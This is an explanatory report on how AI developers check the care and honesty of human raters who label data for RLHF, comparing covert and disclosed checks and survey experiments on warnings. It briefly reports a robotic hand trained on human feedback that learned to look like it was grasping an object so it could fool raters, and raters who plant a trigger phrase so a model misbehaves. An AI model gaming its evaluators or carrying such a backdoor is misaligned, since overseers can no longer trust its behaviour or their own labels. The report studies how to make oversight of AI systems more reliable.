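# Covert versus disclosed quality checks on the humans who supervise AI

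## What are quality checks on human supervisors, and what can be disclosed about them?

Quality checks on human supervisors are tests that AI developers use to see whether the people who judge an AI system's output are working carefully and in good faith. A supervisor is anyone whose judgements train, test or approve an AI system, such as a paid worker who rates a chatbot's answers, the judge of a debate between two models, or an engineer who reviews code that a model wrote. Most of the checks come from survey research and crowdsourcing, where a company splits a job into small tasks for many online workers. Several of these checks stop working once people can recognise them, so a developer has to decide whether to tell supervisors everything about the checks, nothing, or something in between.

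### How human judgements train a model

Developers use human judgements to train models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

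The people come in at the second step. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The chosen answer need not be correct; it only has to beat the other. If the reward model gives the two answers scores *a* and *b*, its predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being labelled the better one, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each label's probability. If the reward model already scores the better answer two points higher, a correct label hardly moves the scores, because the model already gave it a high probability. A wrong label moves them about seven times as much in the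 opposite direction. If 12% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the two effects cancel and the lead stays at two points, however good the better answer is.

AI models now supply much of this feedback. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as low in noise but more biased. He finds that AI feedback has not completely replaced human feedback. Some of the research he reviews gets the best results by sending most items to an AI model and the difficult ones to people. People may therefore label a smaller share of the items, and those items may be harder.

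Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The judges might get help from another AI model or listen to two models argue.

Errors by supervisors do more damage in this setting, for two reasons. First, when the model knows more than people do, the label may be the only evidence anyone has, whereas a colleague or user would probably notice the effects of a bad label if the model knew less. Second, training rewards whatever wins approval, including behaviour approved by mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand that researchers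 trained to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it and could have fooled even fully attentive raters.

### Eight kinds of check

An attention check is a survey item that people who read it almost always answer correctly. In the simplest kind, the instructed response item, the correct answer is stated in the question. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024) placed items such as "Please select 'Moderately Inaccurate' for this item" throughout a 300-question personality questionnaire. They also used implausible statements, called bogus or infrequency items, such as "I eat cement occasionally", and flagged anyone who rated that one as accurate. Both kinds are easy to pass by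 luck. On the study's five-point scale, a person clicking at random passes the instructed item one time in five and the cement item three times in five, because only two of the five answers to the cement item count as failures.

Respondents are far less likely to pass by luck on the instructional manipulation check, which Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced in *Instructional manipulation checks*. It looks like an ordinary question, but its text includes an instruction to do something unusual instead of answering. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, put one into an online survey of the German population. Respondents saw a question about how they would vote in a referendum on leaving the European Union, preceded by an instruction to leave it unanswered and click on the survey's logo, which normally does nothing.

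All three devices test reading, while a gold question tests the work itself. It is an ordinary-looking item whose correct answer the developer already knows. For a preference rater, it might be a pair of answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", one giving Canberra and the other Sydney. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, advises that gold items make up at least 5% of the work and be indistinguishable from the rest.

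For example, a developer following that pattern might hire 500 raters and have each of them label 1,000 pairs of answers, 50 of which are gold questions. The developer would get 475,000 ordinary labels to train on and 25,000 gold answers to judge the raters by. A rater who picks at random would get about 25 of the 50 gold questions right, and a careful rater would get nearly all of them right.

Finding 50 suitable pairs is hard because preferences often have no right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an existing reward model to select "golden questions", the pairs on which its prediction is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove unsuitable ones. In most of the six datasets examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.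 Liu, Cai and colleagues then tested golden questions on 90 raters and compared them with instructed items ("Please select the first option"). Raters who got every golden question right also did better on the ordinary pairs than those who missed one, and this gap was wider than the gap between raters who passed and failed the instructed items. The trial was small, and it measured how well the questions sort raters. The pairs on which a reward model is most certain are also likely to be the easy ones, so a rater can pass them all and still judge harder pairs poorly.

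A planted error is a known fault that the checker puts into otherwise genuine work, such as a changed figure in a summary or a security hole in a program. The supervisor passes by reporting it. The method suits reviewers who find nearly all the work they see to be fine, since AISI notes that it is difficult to stay attentive in that situation. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues recommend a higher share of gold items when most of the work needs no label.

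The remaining checks don't need an answer prepared in advance. A repeated item is a question asked twice. Morning Consult, a polling firm, describes it in *About Our Survey Research Innovation* as a consistency check, which people fail by contradicting themselves. For preference labels, the developer can swap the positions of the two answers the second time to catch anyone who always picks the one on the left. In an audit, a second person looks at the work. Tseng and colleagues distinguish two methods: drawing a random sample of each worker's work, and giving two people the same items independently so that a manager can review their disagreements. They suggest that the manager also check some of the agreements, since two people can agree on a wrong label.

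Finally, timing and activity logs record how long someone spent on each item and what they did there. Very fast work is suspicious, and Rettig and Blom found that reading speed and attention were closely related. But they also found that no fixed cutoff worked as a test by itself, because it would have counted fast readers as inattentive.

### Careless, adversarial and mistaken supervisors

Supervisors can give bad judgements for different reasons. A careless supervisor makes too little effort but isn't aiming for any particular wrong result. In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues point out that payment per item rewards cutting corners, and that some people hand the work to a chatbot. An adversarial supervisor gives false judgements on purpose. For example, they could prefer the harmful answer every time a certain phrase appears in the prompt, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever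 someone uses that phrase. The survey describes this attack, but Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how feasible such attacks were. An honestly mistaken supervisor reads everything and tries hard but still gets it wrong, perhaps because the task is too difficult for them.

Careless and adversarial supervisors also damage the labels in different ways. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who judges properly with some probability and otherwise picks at random. Suppose 90% of careful judgements favour answer A, and a rater pays attention 70% of the time. Then 78% of that rater's labels will favour A (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). This kind of carelessness weakens the preference for A but doesn't reverse it. An adversarial supervisor can reverse the preference on chosen pairs, and so can a group of honest people who share a misconception.

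No single check can separate the three, but a combination can do so partly. The table shows the pattern to expect, based on what each check requires.

| Check | Careless | Adversarial | Honestly mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Fails some | Passes | Passes |
| Gold questions | Misses easy and hard ones alike | Passes, unless the attack happens to touch them | Misses the hard ones |
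| Planted errors | Overlooks obvious faults | Sees them and may keep quiet about some | Overlooks subtle faults |
| Repeated items | Contradicts earlier answers | Consistent | Mostly consistent |
| Audit by a second person | Disagreements all over | Disagreements on one topic or phrase | Disagreements on hard items, if the auditor knows better |
| Timing and activity logs | Often too fast | Normal | Normal or slow |

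Attention checks are nearly useless against an adversary, who has every reason to read closely. The second and third columns are the hardest to tell apart. Someone who reads well but is consistently wrong about one topic might be a saboteur or might believe what they say, and the labels alone often fit both explanations. A conversation helps more. Tseng and colleagues recommend debriefs, in which a manager goes through the disputed items with the workers and asks how they applied the instructions.

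Honest people also fail checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that annotators differ and that there is no true label for each item, so an honest minority preference can be mistaken for error. Even attention checks can fail people who are paying attention. According to *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, Curran and Hauser found that some people did not give the expected answer to such items even after reading them aloud. Rettig and Blom report that others take an impossible statement as a figure of speech, and a few understand the instruction but decline to follow it.

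### Five things a developer can disclose

What people know about a check comes in separate pieces. In the project with 500 raters, the developer could put any of these sentences into the instructions:

| What the developer discloses | What the raters read |
|---|---|
| That checks exist | "We check some of your work." |
| What form they take | "For some pairs we already know the right answer." |
| How often they occur | "About one pair in twenty is a check." |
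| Which items they are | "Pair 412 is a check." |
| What follows from failing | "If you miss more than ten checks, we stop sending you work." |

The pieces are only partly independent. Anyone who knows which items are checks can count them, and each of the other four sentences reveals that checks exist. But a developer can disclose the penalty without disclosing the number of checks, or the reverse.

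If the raters read none of these sentences, the check is covert. It is fully disclosed if they know all five things before they start, but then a lazy rater can do 50 pairs properly and click through the other 950. In a partly disclosed check, the developer announces that checks exist and what happens to those who fail, but keeps the items secret. Brühlmann and colleagues, for example, warned some of their participants that the survey contained "various mechanisms" for catching careless or random answers, and that anyone caught would get no credit and might face further penalties. They did not say how many mechanisms there were or what they looked like.

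*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* describes nearly the reverse choice. Its participants read that "a few questions will be odd or silly" as a way of making sure they were paying attention. The notice disclosed the form of the checks and their rough number but mentioned no penalty. It was meant to keep the strange questions from putting people off.

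Some items also make it obvious that they are checks. A person who follows an instructed response item learns that somebody is checking, as Rettig and Blom observe of most direct tests of attention. A good gold question gives no such hint. *Attention checks and how to use them* (2023) recommends checks that participants find difficult to identify, and calls these covert. That is a looser use of the word, referring to how an item looks. A gold question can be impossible to spot and still belong to a disclosed scheme, if the raters have heard that some questions are gold.

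### Deterrence, detection and training

How much to disclose about a check depends on its purpose. A check may deter carelessness by making people expect to be caught. It may identify careless or hostile supervisors so that their labels can be removed. Or it may train people by showing them their mistakes.

A check can deter people only if they suspect it exists, so announcing checks might deter them even if the checks are few. Detection depends on people treating the check items like all the others, which they will not do if they can tell which items are checks. For detection alone, saying nothing about the checks would seem safest, since even a general warning may lead people to look for them.

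Training is a reason to disclose checks, because people can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. *Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention* describes a trial in which participants who failed an attention check were told immediately and had to answer correctly before continuing. The researchers had invested too much in each participant to discard anyone's data. Visible gold applies the same idea to paid work. The developer reveals each gold question and its correct answer after the worker has answered it. The question can then no longer serve as a covert check, at least for that worker and anyone they talk to. Tseng and colleagues recommend replacing gold questions regularly even when the answers stay secret.

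Partial disclosure is meant to both deter poor work and detect it, and Liu and colleagues analyse a pay scheme of this kind. The company first commits to a base wage plus a bonus for annotators whose answers to gold questions pass a statistical test. Annotators know these terms before they decide how hard to work, but the gold questions look like the rest. The analysis also identifies a drawback of disclosure. Annotators who know the pass mark gain nothing by exceeding it, and as the number of gold questions grows, the level of effort that is best for them settles at the mark. The company therefore has to set the mark at the quality it wants.

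A smaller disclosure question is whether to show workers their running scores. Drawing on a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers, Tseng and colleagues leave this to the manager's discretion, because full transparency may or may not improve how people behave.

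## How common is bad supervision, and how do AI developers check for it now?

Nobody knows how common bad supervision is across the AI industry. A developer's count of the people it removed includes only those caught by some check, and some published accounts omit even that number. One clear figure comes from Meta, which removed more than 350 of the roughly 3,600 annotators on a 2025 project, or about one in ten.

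### Meta's attention tests and written reasons

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India saw four answers to each prompt and picked the one they preferred. A labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so they had less reason to rush than people who earn a fixed amount per item.

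Meta wanted personal opinions, so most prompts had no wrong answer to check for. It therefore added attention tests, which were gold questions that anyone who read them should have got right, because only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, one answer was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

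Every annotator had to complete ten training tasks before starting, and 9.4% of these tasks were attention tests. Meta removed anyone who failed two tests. But many annotators may never have seen a second test, because each person's ten tasks included slightly less than one on average.

Meta also sorted the annotators into groups of 500 by country and language, and let a group start the main work only after it passed at least 85% of its attention tests. Someone clicking at random would pass one test in four, so a group could reach 85% with a fifth of its members clicking at random, as long as everyone else passed every test.

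The written explanations probably revealed more. During training, annotators had to explain every choice, and auditors from Meta and the labelling company graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. At least 85% of a group's explanations had to be medium or high quality. In the main phase, Meta asked for explanations on 28% of the annotations and removed people who kept giving poor explanations. The explanations had to be in English so that the auditors could read them. The labelling company screened for some English, but a careful annotator in Brazil or Italy who wrote it badly could still have looked careless.

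Meta also removed people for "active adversarial behavior", which included pasting the same feedback repeatedly and apparently using AI tools to write it. Those people were probably trying to save effort, and Zhang and colleagues don't report anyone trying to steer the model.

Meta removed at least 8.9% of its annotators, or at least 9.7% if the 3,603 annotators in the dataset include the people it removed, which is unclear. Neither figure measures how common carelessness was, because Meta mainly responded to poor work by giving people more guidance, and it kept anyone who improved. Some of the people it removed may also have been careful but bad at explaining themselves.

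### PrivacyAlign's AI auditor

Checking explanations by hand is slow, and a more recent project gave most of that work to an AI model. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that send emails and messages for a user and sometimes reveal private details. They recruited 599 annotators through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Annotators needed a university degree and at least 200 earlier submissions on the site, with an approval rate of at least 99%. Each annotator judged six pairs of messages. They marked whether each message leaked something private or left out something useful, then chose the better one and explained why.

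The website checked some of the work as annotators did it. It required each explanation to be at least 12 words long. It also showed a warning, which annotators could dismiss, if they contradicted themselves (for instance, by preferring the only message they had marked as leaking private information) or tried to save an item in under 90 seconds.

Afterwards, a language model scored every explanation from 1 to 5 and flagged those that were empty, incoherent or mentioned details that didn't appear in the messages. The researchers then reviewed each annotator with many flags and, if they agreed that the work was poor, deleted everything that person had submitted. They also removed clearly rushed work. Tamber and colleagues don't say how many people they removed.

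This method lets a small team check every explanation, whereas Meta's auditors had to sample. However, it tests how well people explain their choices, and the model is instructed not to work out which message was better. A bad judgement with a specific, coherent explanation would pass, and a chatbot can easily write such an explanation.

### Two opposite approaches from 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published how they had chosen their raters, but they differed on whether raters should agree with researchers.

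Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI found contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, then screened them in four ways:

- They flagged toxic, sexual, political or otherwise sensitive text, and OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers' answers.
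- They ranked several model outputs, and OpenAI again compared them with the researchers.
- They wrote their own replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They said which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and an average score of 6 on the third, but it treated these as rough guides and made the final choice subjectively.

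Anthropic decided not to filter people by agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would be better judges of its answers, so they spot-checked the workers' writing, which was easier to assess than their labels. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also banned a small number whose work was very poor.

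When Anthropic later compared the workers' choices with its researchers' choices, the two agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random between two answers. The workers could have matched the researchers on 26% of the pairs and clicked at random on the rest (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63), or they could have read everything carefully and had different opinions about which answer was more helpful. The labels were good enough to train on, since models that learned from them did much better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. That result doesn't show whether stricter filtering would have worked even better.

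The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, a mistake that more careful checking would have caught. Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, so it would be unfair to call them careless, but the model was still learning from labels that favored invented links.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, attributes the companies' disagreement to what each wanted from its raters. OpenAI wanted them to apply the researchers' preferences to new cases, so a rater who disagreed with the researchers was making a mistake. Anthropic let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and treated their answers as independent evidence. If a developer wants to know what the public prefers, or to let a representative group decide, Coyne argues that it shouldn't test people against its own answers or expect them to agree with each other. Meta's attention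 tests are consistent with this, because they only check whether an answer is relevant.

Screening for agreement also rejects careful people who see things differently, and Casper and colleagues suggested that this might have biased OpenAI's data. They noted that researchers had found ChatGPT models became more politically biased after training on human feedback, though the cause was unclear.

### Why inconsistent raters may not be careless

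A developer that doesn't want to judge people's opinions could instead repeat some items and treat anyone who contradicts an earlier answer as careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who contradict themselves often have no settled opinion.

They studied two existing datasets. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Some prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and in 17% of these cases a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

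The other dataset, PRISM, contains scores for chatbot answers, and some people scored exactly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no real preference | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from the same person |
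| The person formed an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Something went wrong with the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 |

In the Kanye West example, someone can pay attention and still be inconsistent, because the answer might have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But the researchers inferred these causes mostly from the topics of the exchanges, and a careless person could easily have given those three scores to "Hello".

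Their other evidence against carelessness is better. The inconsistency remained among people who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently. It also depended on the wording and the topic, whereas carelessness should affect all topics about equally. Demographics, politics and personality explained little of it, so a developer couldn't easily have screened these people out in advance. Carelessness could still explain some of the inconsistency, since a person can pass an attention check and then stop reading.

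Removing inconsistent raters can change what a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, using the small numbers of ratings per prompt typical in RLHF. This flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of that gap might come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

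A model trained on the filtered ratings would therefore probably be stricter, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the model would be better. A developer that assumes inconsistent raters are careless and removes them might be discarding ratings that reflect honest uncertainty about difficult cases.

### Cheating and sabotage

There is firmer evidence that some paid raters break the rules. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors, out of the thousands who help improve OpenAI's models, had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. The dismissals show that companies sometimes catch raters breaking the rules, but not how many do so without being caught.

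Evidence about sabotage is much harder to find. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the PrivacyAlign researchers describe no confirmed case of it in their accounts of quality control. That is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because their checks were poorly suited to finding it. A saboteur would recognise that a recipe is not a science essay, and could write a sensible explanation for a dishonest choice. An OpenAI applicant could agree with the researchers throughout the screening and give false labels later.

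Hostile workers have the opportunity to sabotage a model's training. Casper and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's workers could talk to the model about anything they liked, so a hostile worker could have chosen the prompts as well as the labels. They also cited attacks on a related method, in which a model learns from example answers, that succeeded with very few false examples.

The harm one person can do also depends on how a developer divides the work. The 20 or so people who produced most of Anthropic's early data contributed about 4% of it each, on average. A PrivacyAlign annotator could contribute at most 6 of the 3,516 annotations, or 0.2%. But a developer can't learn much about anyone from six annotations, while Anthropic could get to know its regular workers by email and in a shared Slack channel.

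Ordinary users are another possible source of false feedback, and a company can't screen them the way OpenAI screened its contractors. Casper and colleagues warned that companies trying to save money might train on feedback from their users, some of whom could be giving bad feedback on purpose.

### What developers told the supervisors

All four projects gave people some information about what good work looked like. They also checked the work in ways people might not have noticed.

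| Project | What people could see | Checks out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Instructions to read carefully and answer honestly; requests for written reasons | Attention tests mixed into training; audits of the reasons |
| PrivacyAlign | Guidelines and a practice example; word limits; warnings about speed and contradictions | An AI model's audit of every explanation; removal of rushed work |
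| InstructGPT | Screening tasks; instructions on judging answers | Comparison with researchers' labels; target scores |
| Anthropic's 2022 project | Advice that "lying isn't helpful"; contact with researchers for selected workers | Spot-checks of writing; later comparison with researchers |

The last column describes the checks but not whether people knew about them. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues reprint the exact instructions, which contain nothing about tests, audits or removals. This suggests the checks were covert, at least at first. But annotators could ask questions during training, the labelling company might have told them more, and those who received extra guidance would have realised someone was reading their work. OpenAI's published excerpts contain nothing about checks either, although its applicants presumably knew the company was assessing them.

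Workers and companies can also disagree about whether a check was disclosed. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers who train AI, uses identity checks and screen monitoring. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this in four European countries, and Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) described the company as "accused of spying on AI trainers". Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not found wrongdoing.

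People can also know that a company is monitoring them without knowing how it judges their work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists "unclear evaluation metrics" among the ways these workers lack control over their jobs.

These gaps make the removal figures hard to interpret. Meta's rate of one in ten might be the rate when people don't expect to be tested, or it might be what remains after most of them have guessed they will be. The published account doesn't show whether a clear warning at the start would have lowered the rate.

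## Does warning people that they will be checked make them more careful?

Warnings sometimes make people more careful, but the experiments give conflicting results on how often and by how much. The biggest gains are in the share of people who pass attention checks. There is less evidence that warnings improve people's other answers, and one warning that seemed to work may just have driven careless people away. All these experiments used surveys, so they are only indirect evidence about people who judge AI output.

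### A warning that raised pass rates

The most favourable result comes from Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?* In November 2012 they gave an online survey to 1,168 people in the United States, randomly divided into five groups. One group went straight to the questions, and each of the other four first read a different message.

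The survey contained two instructional manipulation checks. The newspaper check looked like a question about which sections of a newspaper people liked to read, but the instructions in its text were to tick "Classified" and "None of the above". The country check, which came later, looked like a question about which countries people had heard about in the news, but the instructions were to tick "Mauritania" and "None of the above".

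| Message | What people read | Passed newspaper check | Passed country check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | We check answers carefully, some simple questions test whether you are reading, and we may not be able to use your data if you get them wrong | 66% | 79% |
| Anonymity | The same, with a promise that answers are anonymous | 63% | 77% |
| Commitment | Are you willing to read carefully and answer as well as you can? | 46% | 76% |
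| Feedback | At the end, you will see how your opinions compare with the nation's | 39% | 69% |
| None | Nothing | 38% | 64% |

The audit message was a partial disclosure, since it didn't reveal how many checks there were or where. People who read it also spent longer on each question and skipped fewer questions than the unwarned group, so they did more than look out for trick questions. People who read the commitment message did better only on the checks, and their gain on the newspaper check was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The promise of feedback had no clear effect on attention.

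The audit message's advantage shrank from 28 percentage points on the newspaper check to 15 on the country check. The warning may have worn off, but the unwarned group also did much better the second time. The country check might have been easier, or the newspaper check might have led people to expect another one.

### What the voting records showed

Clifford and Jerit worried that people who feel watched might give answers that make them look good, so they asked seven questions that tempt people to do so, on subjects such as voting, racial attitudes, going to church and texting while driving. The unwarned group gave an average of about four and a half flattering answers out of seven, and none of the messages changed that average.

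The effects differed by education, though. The commitment and feedback messages each added about 0.4 flattering answers among people with a university degree, but reduced the number among people who hadn't finished high school. The pattern for the audit message was similar but weaker, and could have been due to chance.

At least some of the extra flattering answers were untrue. Clifford and Jerit compared people's answers with official records of who was registered and who had voted in 2010, because educated people do vote more and the messages might just have made them answer more accurately. They found that 34% of nonvoters said they had voted, and 39% of unregistered people said they were registered. Among graduates, the feedback message raised both kinds of false claim by about 31 percentage points, although only the result for voting was statistically significant.

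These estimates are rough because only 163 people in the survey were unregistered, or about 33 in each of the five groups, and Clifford and Jerit then divided them by education. But the pattern was similar on both questions, and there were also signs that the messages made less educated people more honest about being registered.

A warning that pushes two groups in opposite directions can distort comparisons between them even if the overall average stays the same. The correlation between education and registration was 0.15 in the official records and 0.12 in the answers of the unwarned group, but between 0.25 and 0.36 in the groups that had read a message. The unwarned group's answers therefore gave a more accurate estimate of this correlation.

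Something similar could happen with preference labels. A rater who feels watched might choose the answer that seems more respectable over the one they prefer. This is a guess, because nobody in this experiment was judging AI output. The effect would be a particular problem for a developer that wants people's honest opinions, as Meta did for Community Alignment.

### A sterner warning that most people skimmed

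Brühlmann and colleagues tested their harsher warning, which threatened penalties, on 812 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each earned $1.82 for a personality questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. One group read the warning, another had to type it out, and a control group did not see it.

The researchers measured carelessness in nine ways. They counted how many of six attention checks each person failed, asked people how diligent they had been, and timed each page. The other six measures were statistical, such as whether people gave similar answers to questions with similar meanings and opposite answers to questions with opposite meanings, and how often they gave the same answer many times in a row.

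Reading the warning produced no clear improvement on any of the nine. In the group that read it, 48% failed at least one attention check, compared with 45% of the control group.

Many of them probably had not read it properly. The page had 56 words, and half of the group spent eight seconds or less on it. Reading it all in that time would require at least 420 words a minute, well above most people's normal speed.

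Typing the warning was much harder to avoid. The researchers displayed it as an image so that nobody could copy and paste it, and people could continue only when their text was a 98% match. Half of them took more than three minutes. This group did better than the control group on five measures:

| Measure | Improvement (d) |
|---|---|
| Opposite answers to opposite questions | 0.25 |
| Variety of answers | 0.21 |
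| Self-reported diligence | 0.18 |
| Consistency between two halves of each scale | 0.17 |
| Similar answers to similar questions | 0.16 |

Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The last two of the small gains in the table lost statistical significance when the researchers used a test that makes fewer assumptions about the data. More varied answers can also be a sign of random clicking. The share of people who failed at least one attention check fell to 37%, but the number of failures per person wasn't significantly lower than in the control group.

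The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from just reading the warning. With about 270 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.216. With an effect of that size, the average person who read the warning would be more careful than about 59% of people who didn't. The estimated effects of reading the warning were all about 0.1 or lower, which is too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Brühlmann and colleagues had calculated that they would need 3,657 people to reliably detect the smallest effect reported in an earlier experiment, but they could afford only 810.

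But sample size can't explain why their result differs from Clifford and Jerit's. The rise from 38% to 66% on the newspaper check equals a *d* of more than 0.5, and an experiment with 270 people per group would very probably detect an effect that large.

### Greater effort or fewer careless people?

The typing group also ended with only 229 people, compared with 289 in the control group, because more people gave up when they saw what they had to do. The gains from typing may therefore have come from the warning making people try harder or from careless people leaving, and the experiment can't separate the two.

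The typing group may have done better on the attention checks only because careless people left. In the control group, 159 people passed all six checks and 130 failed at least one. In the typing group, 144 passed them all and 85 failed at least one. Suppose the typing group had also started with 289 people who were just like the control group, and 60 of them left. If 45 of those 60 would have failed a check and 15 would have passed them all, the pass rate would have risen from 55% to 63% without anyone trying harder. The numbers would be the same if the people who left were no more careless than the others and some of those who stayed became more careful. The people who left didn't answer the personality questions, so there is no way to check whether they were more careless.

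The time people took doesn't show which explanation is right either. The typing group spent about four and a half minutes longer on the whole survey than the control group, but typing the warning took them about five minutes on average, so they spent no more time on the questions themselves. Under either explanation, they should have spent more time per question, because careful people tend to be slower. This is a reason to doubt that much changed.

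A better control group would have typed out a text of the same length that contained no warning. About as many people who dislike typing should then have dropped out of each group, so any remaining difference would have come from what the warning said, not from having to do a tedious task first.

Blackmore (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Warnings at Reducing the Prevalence of Insufficient Effort Responding*, provides better evidence that warnings can increase effort. Her participants were 287 students taking part for course credit. She told one group that a multiple-choice quiz at the end would test whether they had paid attention, and that they might not receive credit if they failed. They had to type answers to two questions about this warning before continuing. The warned group ended with 139 people and the unwarned group with 148, so there is little sign that the warning drove people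 away. The warned students did better on four of ten measures of carelessness, with effects between 0.42 and 0.53, about twice as large as the gains from typing in the MTurk experiment.

Selection can also change what kind of people remain. In *Insufficient Effort Responding on Mturk Surveys*, Cyr tried several ways of preventing carelessness among 1,071 MTurk workers. The groups differed in how careless they were, and also in how agreeable and conscientious they appeared to be. If the groups were alike at the start, either different kinds of people stayed in each one or the instructions changed how people described themselves.

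The labels get better either way, but a developer still has reason to care which of these happens, because some of the people who leave are careful and have to be replaced. Losing careless people can also make a group less representative. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) points out that habitually careless respondents tend to be less conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable, so deleting their data can bias the results. Driving them away before they start would have the same effect. And having to spend three minutes typing out a warning would not deter a hostile supervisor who wants to damage the model.

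### Other warnings, pledges and interruptions

Several other teams have tested warnings, and Blackmore and Brühlmann et al. describe most of these experiments. In 2012 Huang and colleagues told undergraduates that "sophisticated statistical control methods" would detect careless answers, and that anyone caught would lose course credit. The students answered more consistently and gave fewer long runs of identical answers.

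In the same year, Meade and Craig reminded students that the university's academic integrity policy covered their answers, and had them sign a statement that they had been careful and honest. This had no measurable effect on carelessness, and it made the students like the study less. Asking students to identify themselves helped a little, in that they agreed with fewer absurd statements and rated their own attention more highly. This may work by making an online survey feel less impersonal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* lists the lack of human contact in such surveys as one factor related to carelessness.

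Huang, Bowling and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Insufficient Effort Responding with an Infrequency Scale*, used milder wording. They told people that there were several ways to assess how careful they were, but didn't threaten them with anything. Breitsohl and Steidelmüller later used the same wording. Toich, Schutt and Fisher (2022), in *Do you get what you pay for?*, compared positive warnings, negative warnings and no warning among MTurk workers and students. They found no support for using either kind of warning. Brühlmann and colleagues took their harsh warning from this experiment.

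| Experiment | Penalty mentioned | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2012 | Loss of course credit | Consistency of answers; fewer long runs |
| Meade and Craig, 2012 | None, only a reference to university policy | Nothing |
| Berinsky and colleagues, 2014 | Answers not accepted | Pass rates, by 8 percentage points |
| Huang, Bowling and colleagues, 2014 | None | Participants' self-reports |
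| Breitsohl and Steidelmüller | None | Reliability of the survey's scales |
| Blackmore, 2014 | Loss of course credit | Attention checks, a quiz, self-reported diligence |
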